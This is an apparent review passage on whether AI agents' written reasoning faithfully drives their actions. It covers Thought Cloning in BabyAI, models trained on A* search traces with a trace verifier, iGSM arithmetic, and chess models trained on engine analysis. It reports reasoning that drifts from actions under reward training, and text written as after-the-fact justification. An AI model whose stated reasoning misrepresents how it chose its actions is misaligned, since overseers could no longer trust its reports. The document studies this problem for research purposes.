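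The final agent had less incentive to rely on its stated thoughts. Once teacher forcing declined, the Action Generator often received a wrong thought, but the loss still compared its move with the bot's correct one. Whenever the mission and observations were enough to work out that move, the Action Generator could reduce its loss by ignoring the thought. The schedule that taught the agent to recover from wrong thoughts may therefore also have taught it to act without using its thoughts. Hu and Clune did not test for this.

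The Thought Cloning agent could have learned to act without using the sentences it generates. The behavioral cloning baseline, which is the same network as the Action Generator without its sentence input, solved 91.2% of ordinary missions, so the mission and the observations are enough to solve that many. This does not show that the Thought Cloning agent ignored its sentences, but neither its success rate nor its declaration score can rule that out.

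Hu and Clune describe an episode in which a purple ball blocks the way to a purple box. The agent writes that it will remove the ball, removes it, and then writes about the box again. They present this as a case where it is easy to see why the agent acts as it does. But seeing the ball could have caused the sentence and the moves separately. The sentence would then give a sensible reason for the detour without helping to cause it.

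One could not close this route by removing the observations, as the maze formula does with the map. The sentences don't specify individual turns and steps, so the Action Generator needs the observations to navigate. But one could withhold only the mission. The agent could then learn its goal only from its own sentences, so if a sentence omitted the goal or got it wrong, the mistake would show up in the agent's behavior.

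Of the four questions about an agent's words, Hu and Clune answer the one about consistency, for actions other than navigation. They partly answer the one about causal use by showing that supplying better words improves the agent's performance. The loss trains the agent to be accurate about the teacher, but they report success rates and declaration scores, not the share of sentences that matched the bot's plan on new missions. They did not examine the agent's activations, so they leave the question of faithfulness open.

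### Later work

Hu and Clune hoped to apply their method to online videos of people talking while they play games or do chores. One obstacle, as *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) points out, is that the method needs a thought for every step of every demonstration. The robot study *Do What You Say* used a language model, Gemini, to annotate videos of demonstrations by dividing them into short text plans. This makes the approach practical for robots, but the demonstrator's actual plan is no longer known. Gemini's text describes what the demonstrator seemed to be doing, and there is no stack of subgoals to check it against.

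That study used a similar loss, a weighted sum of a text term and an action term, but found the reverse of the pattern in BabyAI. On familiar tasks, the robot's text plans were always correct, and most failures occurred because its movements did not carry out the plan. When control is difficult, an agent can therefore state a correct plan and still fail to execute it.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) applied thought cloning outside navigation, to a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between buttons with unknown average rewards. Their reference program was a standard algorithm called UCB, which scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having had few tries, then presses the button with the highest score. They trained language models on 32,000 games played by UCB, either with the calculations written out or with the moves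 alone. Both versions came close to UCB's performance, with no visible difference between them, so we cannot tell from good play in this game whether a model uses the written calculations.

A separate experiment had Gemma2 27B, an ordinary language model, write out the UCB calculation and act on it. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it pressed the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button its own calculation favoured only 21% of the time. The reference program here is known exactly, and the model's written calculations match it well but its actions do not.

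Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, examined why written reasoning improves robots' performance. They trained a model to write its reasoning before acting, but left the reasoning out of some training examples so that the model could also act without it. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, this model succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing any reasoning. A model that always wrote its reasoning succeeded 90.8% of the time, and both clearly outperformed a model trained without reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to write the reasoning during training rather than from writing it during the task. On a more varied set of real-robot tasks, however, writing the reasoning during the task improved performance.

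This result does not transfer directly to Thought Cloning. In Chen and colleagues' robots, the same network produces the reasoning and the actions, so learning one can improve the other. Hu and Clune's generators have separate weights, and the bot's sentences can reach the Action Generator only as input. But Chen and colleagues also tested supplying the reasoning as input only during training, without teaching the model to write it. That gave a small improvement of 2.9 percentage points, so seeing sentences during training can help an agent later, even if it never learns to produce them. Blanking the sentences of a trained Thought Cloning agent would show how much it still relies on them.

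*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents can choose actions without relying on their stated reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained language models to reason and then act in simulated household tasks, science experiments and the use of software tools. At several points in training, they compared the action a model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when made to answer immediately. Both kinds of action improved, and those chosen after reasoning remained better, but their advantage did not grow. When the researchers inserted reasoning that pointed to a different action, models later in training were less likely to follow it.

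They trace this to the training signal for the actions. The prompt contains the task and the history so far. It is usually much longer than the reasoning and already narrows down the next action, so training strengthens the direct connection from prompt to action. In tasks with short prompts, the agreement between the models' immediate answers and their reasoned ones did not increase much. When the researchers removed the action part of the loss from some training examples, the models usually did better on unfamiliar tasks. Thought Cloning meets similar conditions, since the mission and observations are often enough to determine the next move and every move is included in the loss. Its agents may also have come to rely less on their words as training went on, but nobody has reported that comparison for them.

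Agents may usually act partly on the written reasoning and partly on other inputs. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a robot model a wrong instruction together with the correct reasoning. The correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, but the rate remained 38.0 points below normal.

Even when reasoning influences an action, the sentence that announces the action may come after the choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model in a small grid world with a key, a locked door and known optimal moves. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preference typically settled about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, they could identify the point where the text committed to a move. The preference had settled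 before that point in all but one, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow the inserted text, so the earlier text helped determine the move. The model would do well on a test of whether it announces its actions before taking them, even though it had usually made its choice before the announcement.

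## Checking a model's written search against the A* algorithm

The BabyAI sentences leave out the bot's path search, so they can't show how an agent works out its route. Other researchers have trained models to write out a complete A* search, cell by cell, before giving a route. A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and its rules are exact, so a second program can check whether a model's written search obeys them. Models trained this way sometimes give a correct route after a search that breaks the rules. Such a search lacks trace validity, but that doesn't tell us whether it is faithful, because a model could use a flawed search to choose its route or ignore a perfect one.

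### A* on a small grid

Consider a maze with nine cells, where an agent can move up, down, left or right. It starts at (1, 0), meaning column 1 and row 0, and has to reach (2, 2).

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | free | wall | goal |
| Row 1 | free | free | free |
| Row 0 | free | start | wall |

A* keeps two lists of cells. The open list holds cells that it has found but not yet explored, and the closed list holds cells that it has explored. It scores each cell n by

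f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number of steps from n to the goal. For mazes, the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, |x_n − x_goal| + |y_n − y_goal|, which is how many steps the agent would need if there were no walls.

At each turn, A* moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list. It then adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, unless it has already found a path to them that is at least as short. When it closes the goal, it follows the path back to the start. Each step reduces the Manhattan distance to the goal by at most one, which guarantees that the path is as short as possible.

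A trace records each change to the lists. A "create" line adds a cell to the open list, and a "close" line moves a cell to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's column and row, then its costs g and h, each with a "c" in front.

| Line | Trace | f | What A* does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | create 1 0 c0 c3 | 3 | Opens the start |
| 2 | close 1 0 c0 c3 | 3 | Explores the start |
| 3 | create 0 0 c1 c4 | 5 | Finds the cell to the left |
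| 4 | create 1 1 c1 c2 | 3 | Finds the cell above |
| 5 | close 1 1 c1 c2 | 3 | Explores it, since it has the lowest f |
| 6 | create 0 1 c2 c3 | 5 | Finds another cell on the left |
| 7 | create 2 1 c2 c1 | 3 | Finds the cell below the goal |
| 8 | close 2 1 c2 c1 | 3 | Explores it |
| 9 | create 2 2 c3 c0 | 3 | Finds the goal |
| 10 | close 2 2 c3 c0 | 3 | Closes the goal and stops |

The plan is (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2). A* found two cells on the left but never explored them, because a cell with a lower f was always available.

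### Training models to write the search

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained some transformers to write a trace in this format followed by a plan, and others to write only the plan. The models that wrote traces found optimal plans for new tasks more often, even when trained on a tenth as many examples.

The researchers then tried to shorten the traces for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. They had a model write 32 traces for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on the traces they kept. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new puzzles optimally, with traces 26.8% shorter on average than those of A*.

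Lehnert and colleagues checked their models' traces only when A* broke ties in a fixed way, which gave each maze a single correct trace. The models that wrote traces reproduced it exactly, over thousands of tokens, for more than 90% of test mazes. When A* broke ties at random, as it did for all the Sokoban puzzles, a task had many correct traces. The researchers then checked whether any of 64 attempts produced an optimal plan, but did not check the trace before it. They therefore did not establish that Searchformer's shorter traces were still valid searches.

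That gap matters for the claim that Searchformer improved on its teacher, A*. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) objects that A* is already provably optimal, but Lehnert and colleagues compared the number of search steps, not the quality of the routes. Still, a shorter trace is evidence of a more efficient search only if its lines still make up a search.

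*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained models on traces of breadth-first and depth-first search, instead of A*, in a number game called Countdown. The player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 make 18, because 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The training traces included dead ends, and only 57% of the traces reached the target. A model trained on them solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for a model trained only on perfect solutions.

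Gandhi and colleagues also found that, in its written searches, the model got 0.8% of its moves between states wrong and made about two arithmetic errors per trace. Further training on successful attempts reduced these errors. They counted a problem as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in the trace, so they had no separate answer to compare with the trace. Neither team measured how often a correct answer followed an invalid trace.

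### A verifier with seven error types

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues made that comparison in *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026). They trained two models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The first, here called the Wilson model, learned from mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. The second, here called the random-wall model, learned from mazes in Searchformer's style, where 30% to 50% of cells are randomly placed walls and routes can form loops.

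Their verifier reads a trace line by line and carries out each operation on its own open and closed lists. It can report seven types of error, which the small maze can illustrate.

| Error | What has gone wrong | Example in the small maze |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line is malformed | "create 1 c1 c2" |
| Wall exploration | A line refers to a wall | "create 1 2 c2 c1" after line 5 |
| Invalid neighbour | A new cell is not next to the last closed cell | "create 0 2 c1 c2" after line 2 |
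| Already closed | A line refers to a cell that is already closed | Line 2 appears twice |
| Not in open list | A line closes a cell that is not open | Line 8 without line 7 |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends before closing the goal | The trace stops at line 9 |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The plan is not the path that the trace leads to | Lines 1–10, then a plan through the wall at (1, 2) |

Suppose a model writes the small maze's trace but omits line 7. Line 1 puts the start in the verifier's open list, and line 2 moves it to the closed list. Lines 3 and 4 add (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are both free cells next to the start. Line 5 closes (1, 1), which is allowed because it is open. Line 6 adds (0, 1). The next line is "close 2 1 c2 c1", but the open list contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the verifier reports "not in open list" and marks the trace invalid. If the model then writes (1, 0),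 (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), its plan is still correct.

The verifier is strict about single slips like this, but none of the seven errors covers closing an open cell whose f is not the lowest. A valid trace is therefore a legal search of the maze, but not necessarily the one A* would have made. For example, a trace that explored (0, 0) before (1, 1) could pass, although A* would never do that.

### Correct plans after invalid traces

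Valmeekam and colleagues tested both models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. The Wilson model found a correct plan for 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those plans had valid traces. The random-wall model found a correct plan for 56.2% of random-wall mazes, and 81.1% of those plans had valid traces. The researchers also ran the verifier on Lehnert and colleagues' original maze models and again found many correct plans with invalid traces.

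In a separate experiment, a model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested on easier and harder mazes.

| Length of the A* trace, in tokens | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 (easier) | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 (harder) | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 (hardest) | 16.2% | 51.8% |

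If the model had learned A* itself, it should have been able to continue for another thousand tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it had learned the algorithm's style without its mechanism. The falling accuracy supports this conclusion, but a network that ran the right procedure with occasional errors could show the same decline. A single error invalidates a trace, so longer traces would be valid less often even if the error rate per line stayed the same.

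### Two percentages that are easy to swap

Valmeekam and colleagues use the wrong test to conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct plan. They argue that if it did, all correct plans would have valid traces. But suppose a model solves 100 mazes, 50 of them with valid traces, and never fails after a valid trace. A valid trace then predicts a correct plan perfectly, even though only half of the correct plans have one.

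Their error counts let us estimate the other percentage. Over all five types of maze, the Wilson model's traces were valid, meaning they obeyed the rules of A*, in about 51% of responses, including the 8% where the plan did not match the trace. Combined with the accuracy figures, these counts imply that about 82% of valid traces led to a correct plan, while about 96% of correct plans had valid traces.

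Valmeekam and colleagues call the mismatches a lack of faithfulness between trace and answer, though strictly they are failures of consistency. The mismatches do show that the model doesn't always copy its plan from the path in its trace.

In a later study of arithmetic, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order. They used iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems with a known list of the quantities each step needs. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on correct solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems. The results on 4,096 problems with 23 operations were as follows.

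| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

Answers were correct 94% of the time after a valid trace and 32% of the time after an invalid one. A reader who could check the traces would therefore learn a lot about whether to trust the answers. But a correct answer did not guarantee a valid trace, since only 68% of correct answers had one.

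### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the traces matters by shuffling them among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct plan but had a trace from a search of an unrelated maze. Models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, usually because they began by closing another maze's start cell. Their plans were still often better than those of models trained on correct traces.

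| Test mazes | Wilson model, correct traces | Wilson model, swapped traces | Random-wall model, correct traces | Random-wall model, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal (one route, many short dead ends) | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first (one route, long corridors) | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves) | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
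| Random-wall | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

A Wilson model trained without traces solved only 10.0% of Wilson mazes, so even swapped traces helped greatly. For the random-wall model, swapped traces kept their advantage when the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point. When they mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) offers some support. In its shortest-path task, models learned best from the longest traces, which backtracked systematically. The paper's proposed explanation is that the next token was easier to predict in these traces.

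Swapped traces may also help simply because more tokens let the network do more computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that meaningless filler text improves accuracy across several tasks and models. It also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

Training on correct traces may also have a drawback. The model must write thousands of tokens that fit the given maze, and if it loses track of the search, it may never reach a plan. Malformed lines were the first error in 31% of the random-wall model's responses after training on correct traces, but in 4% after training on swapped ones. A model trained on swapped traces can write a search of any maze and then work out the route separately.

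For such a model, we can be fairly confident that the trace does not describe how it found the route, because the trace is a search of a different maze and the traces in its training data were unrelated to the mazes in the questions. This conclusion does not extend to the models trained on correct traces, which are different networks. The experiment shows that a model can perform well without meaningful traces, but a model that does write meaningful traces could still use them.

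The pattern also changed when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on a large body of text. This time the traces were in structured English.

| Test mazes | Plan only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
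| Random-wall | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with the others because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model. But training on plans alone did too. Compared with plans alone, correct traces helped considerably on depth-first mazes while swapped traces brought no real benefit anywhere, so the content of the traces made a difference in this model.

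### Reward training

Valmeekam and colleagues next trained their models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score best. The reward depended on the solution, not the trace. On its own type of maze, the random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct plans that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

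Multiplying the figures shows that the share of all mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%. Extra mazes solved with invalid traces therefore can't fully explain the falling percentage, and the model had stopped writing valid traces for some mazes where it previously would have. Across all test mazes, the proportion of responses whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't open rose from 18% to 40%. The model made this error in the hand-checked example, where it skipped a "create" line.

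This doesn't happen in every case. On Wilson mazes, reward training raised the Wilson model's accuracy from 79.9% to 89.6%, and validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The accuracy of the version trained on swapped traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, with no valid traces. Reward training therefore had no consistent effect on validity, as expected when the reward does not depend on it.

A drop in validity doesn't necessarily mean a drop in faithfulness. The random-wall model may have learned to leave out lines it doesn't need. Its trace would then break the rules of A*, but the model could still be using it as much as before. Or the model may have begun to find the route without the trace. The validity scores are compatible with both explanations.

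### Trace length and difficulty

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's trace largely does not depend on the difficulty of the problem, although people often take a long chain of thought as a sign that a model is working harder on a difficult one. They compared the length of each model's traces with the length of the trace A* needed for the same maze. Over all test mazes, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.008 for the Wilson model and 0.197 for the random-wall model.

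Their more detailed results are more mixed. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.41 and 0.51 for the two models. For the Wilson model, it was 0.98 on Wilson mazes, where harder mazes almost always got longer traces, but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. Many traces also reached the 32,000-token limit, and a few extreme lengths can greatly reduce a Pearson correlation.

Trace length therefore followed difficulty on familiar mazes but not on unfamiliar ones. Valmeekam and colleagues think even the link on familiar mazes may reflect only the training data. They cite a test from their companion paper, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), in which the Wilson model attempted 100 trivial problems with no maze between start and goal. It solved five and often wrote until it ran out of space.

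Larger models may behave differently. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the effort people need for the same problems. In addition problems, for example, carrying a digit makes the problem harder, but by an amount that depends on the format. The length of the models' reasoning showed a similar pattern, and the match was closer in larger models. If the text played no part in reaching the answer, it is unclear why its length would follow these details. The paper does not claim that the match makes the text faithful.

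### Why validity does not settle faithfulness

An invalid trace can still produce the correct answer. In one iGSM problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The task is to count the organs in the marsh, with all arithmetic using remainders after division by 23. The correct method adds each manatee's glands and ilea (21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16), then multiplies by the number of manatees (21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14). A trace that instead added the number of manatees to the number of ilea per manatee would be invalid, because that sum is meaningless in this problem. But it would contain the same numbers, so a network that calculated from its own text would still reach 14.

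Such lucky errors were common. Of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces on the longest iGSM problems, 234 involved a wrong quantity or step that happened to give the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the mistake's effect.

Puduppully and colleagues also shuffled the tokens in roughly the first third of each training trace. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. The damaged traces helped, most likely because the unshuffled part still contained useful steps.

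There is also evidence that models depend on text they did not write. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), three versions of one model exchanged their written solutions to addition problems. Accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the solution, not on which one used it to answer. In *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024), a model solved 73% of Countdown problems when given the first correct step and 92% when given the first two.

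Even a valid trace may have no influence on the model's plan. When Qwen3-8B was trained on correct traces, all of its correct plans for Wilson mazes had valid traces. But a version that wrote no trace solved 99.7% of the same mazes, so a network of this size can find the route internally. The version that writes traces may also do this, and write out a perfect A* search without using it. A trace that the model does use can still omit much of the computation. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models trained on shortened Countdown searches did part of the search internally without losing accuracy.

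A trace can also be invalid because the model's search was faulty and the trace recorded it faithfully. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to intervene on the text or the activations.

### Should anyone read traces as thoughts?

Kambhampati and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the maze experiments, argue that terms such as "reasoning trace" are misleading. Many reasoning models learn from rewards that depend only on the final answer, so training does not ensure that the text is a sound derivation. Words such as "aha" or "wait" resemble human notes, but a person who writes "aha" has changed their mind, while the only change for the model's next step is one more token in its input. They think that treating the text as thought gives users false confidence and leads researchers to study its length and readability for the wrong reasons.

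They still accept that the text improves performance, and they don't object to research on how it helps the model. Valmeekam and colleagues add that such text can mean something to people but doesn't have to, and that any meaning may be left over from the training data. They suggest that the text works like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not anyone can understand it. For safety-critical uses, they recommend having a third party verify the solution instead of relying on the text. That is practical for a maze, where a program can check the route, but much harder when nobody has a reliable test of the outcome.

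The strongest reply comes from the iGSM experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, who include two of the maze researchers. They trained a model on traces swapped between word problems. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 20% of those with 15, compared with 99% for a model trained on correct traces. With 20 or more operations, it did little better than the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero. It also did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace. On long problems, the extra tokens were not enough, and the content of the trace mattered.

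Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of test differ in how many sequential steps they require. An unfamiliar maze has a different structure but the same size, whereas a longer word problem requires more calculations in sequence. A transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes its next token, so it needs to write down intermediate results for a long calculation. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found a similar contrast in small transformers. It found no clear causal link between individual tokens of the written reasoning and the answer when the models compared or sorted items, but a strong link when they had to look up one fact in order to look up another.

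This reply limits what one can conclude from the mazes, but it does not make the text trustworthy. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may need its trace and still write a wrong derivation. On the longest problems, 384 of the 750 invalid traces that accompanied correct answers had no errors of form or arithmetic. The checker found their mistakes only by comparing each step with a list of the quantities that the problem required, and nobody has such a list for ordinary chains of thought.

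## Chess models trained on an engine's analysis

A program can check a written maze search line by line, but people usually want a model to explain itself in ordinary prose. Chess is a useful middle case because a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human, can check many claims a model might make about a position, such as which side is winning. Researchers use engines to produce training examples and to score models' reasoning. But engines output conclusions, and text built from that output leaves out most of how the engine reached them.

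### What an engine reports

Stockfish, the best-known engine, searches ahead through possible moves and replies. It assumes each side will play its best move, skips branches that cannot affect the result, and uses a neural network to score the positions where it stops searching.

For any position, Stockfish can list the best candidate moves. Each comes with a score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and a principal variation, the line of best play that the engine expects to follow. The chess site Lichess converts the score into a win rate:

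win rate = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)) − 1).

An advantage of one pawn gives a win rate of about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns gives about 75%.

### From engine output to written reasoning

The simplest way to turn this output into text is to fill in a template. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, using the engine's top three moves in each position. For each move, their template gives any capture or check, a likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the win rate. The text then recommends the move with the highest win rate.

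A language model can write more natural prose. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the engine's best line and told it to write as if it were discovering the solution, without hinting that it already had the answer. A small model trained on 8,000 examples solved 20.1% of test puzzles, compared with 16.3% when Gemini was not told to pretend. But the text describes a discovery that never took place, so it is justification after the fact by design.

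*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) came closer to recording a search. Its program uses Stockfish's scores to sample some moves and replies, builds a small tree from them, and describes in words how it compares the branches and abandons weak ones. The program does make these comparisons, but they aren't part of Stockfish's own search.

### Why the engine is a weaker reference than the BabyAI bot

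The BabyAI bot's subgoals drive its moves, but in Kim and colleagues' template, only Stockfish's evaluation has a comparable role. Suppose that a rook captures a pawn and also threatens an unstoppable checkmate. The template would mention the capture, a true remark based on the rules of chess. But Stockfish would choose the same move without the pawn because of the checkmate, so the capture doesn't explain the choice.

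The engine produces its evaluation by searching a very large number of positions, but the text keeps only one line per move. When a language model writes the prose, even the facts can be wrong. In one of Dionisopoulos and colleagues' training examples, the model had the engine's line and its change in score, but still falsely explained that a pawn move would leave Black with less material.

Comparing a model's text with an engine's analysis therefore only partly answers the first question, whether w matches z. The comparison can show that the text agrees with the engine's conclusions, but not with its reasons, because those aren't recorded.

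### Training on single moves or on whole lines

Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied how training data affects a model's later reasoning. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model that proposed a legal move only 8% of the time. They first trained it to imitate examples from several datasets.

| Dataset | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|
| Rejection Sampling | Reasoning by a larger language model, kept only if its answer was good enough |
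| Guided Synthetic | A language model's explanation of an engine line |
| Verbalized Alpha-Beta Pruning | The sampled search tree, in words |
| Factual Board Answering | Short answers to questions such as whether a king is in check |
| Best Move | The engine's move alone, such as "f4g2" (from f4 to g2) |
| Best Line | Four to six moves of best play by both sides, then the change in score |

They then used reinforcement learning on four tasks: choosing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The model wrote out its reasoning first, but the reward depended on the answer.

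Best Move and Best Line worked best, especially with small amounts of the other data mixed in. The researchers therefore trained larger versions on 60 million tokens of each mixture, and a third model on both mixtures in turn. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on about 16,000 problems.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful if it is inconsistent with the chosen move. They had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score this consistency from 1 to 10. In one example that scored 1, the chess model discussed moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then answered "b2b3", a move it had not mentioned. In terms of the four questions, this score measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

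| After reinforcement learning | Best Move mixture | Best Line mixture | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed moves that were legal | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of those moves (0 = worst, 1 = best) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Correct choice of the best of five | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Correct choice of the worst of five | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Moves named in the reasoning that were legal | 83% | 88% | 90% |
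| Reasoning quality, before → after | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

Reasoning quality is the average of the judge's scores for faithfulness, effectiveness and efficiency. No score can be lower than 1, so an average of 2.2 means the Best Move model scored below 5 for faithfulness. Its reasoning had become less consistent with its moves, although it chose stronger moves than the Best Line model when it could choose any legal move. The Best Line model played at a broadly similar level, and its reasoning stayed largely consistent with its moves.

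The Best Move model's text also became more accurate in one respect. After reinforcement learning, 83% of the moves it named were legal, up from 48% before. Someone who checked only such facts would have seen the reasoning improve and missed that its link to the answer had weakened.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on lines teaches a model how positions develop and what they are worth, which it can then put into words. They suggest that a model trained on single moves may instead choose its move internally and then try to rationalize it, but they did not test this explanation. The Best Line examples also begin with the best move, so both models were trained to go straight from the board to a move. The Best Line model's text could agree with its answer because the model derived the answer from the text, or because it worked out both from the position.

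The advantage of training on lines also depended on scale. In smaller runs with 15 million tokens, reasoning quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 with Best Line data and from 4.7 to 3.1 with the Best Line mixture. All the experiments used the same base model, and the judge's faithfulness scores correlated only moderately with scores from two human experts on the team (0.68 and 0.43). Still, the model trained on both mixtures played best and kept most of its reasoning quality, so strong play does not require inconsistent reasoning.

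### Rewarding claims that the engine can check

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by rewarding the reasoning as well as the move. They first trained models on 10,000 of their template texts, which made the models state their claims in a fixed format that a program could read. In reinforcement learning, the total reward was

R = R_format + R_move + (w₁r₁ + … + w₇r₇),

where each r is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim and each w is its weight. Six kinds of claim concern the position: the win rate, the advantage in pawns, the continuation, captures, checks and forced mates. The seventh score depends on whether the final move is the one to which the model gave the highest win rate.

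A win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's and none if it is more than 10 points away, with credit falling linearly in between. If the engine gives 70% and the model writes 74%, the score is 1 − (4 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1), or about 0.61. During training, the weights shift towards the claims the model gets wrong most often. Models soon learned to identify checks, so the weight for checks fell from one seventh to 0.05, while the weight for continuations rose to 0.24.

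The table compares three stages or methods of training for two models. The win-rate error is the average gap between the model's figure and the engine's, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Move matches highest stated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, templates only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
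| Qwen3-8B, then reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, templates only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

The win-rate error measures accuracy about the teacher, but only for the engine's conclusions. The last column measures consistency. Rewarding only the move made both worse, even though the models had started with well-structured reasoning. Rewarding the claims as well reversed this without making play worse. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics, where a small model's final answer matched its reasoning 62% of the time after training with rewards for the answer alone and 89% of the time when its steps were rewarded too.

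Kim and colleagues probably overstate the result when they interpret the 31.2% as meaning that nearly 70% of the Llama model's moves contradict its own analysis. Some of the apparent contradictions may be missing analysis, because their scoring counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, and they observed that models rewarded only for the move often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one to every move. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the error reached 100 points and consistency fell to zero, as expected if the model had stopped stating win rates.

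Even the rewarded text was often wrong. Qwen3-8B described captures correctly only 62% of the time, and 38% of the moves in its continuations matched the engine's.

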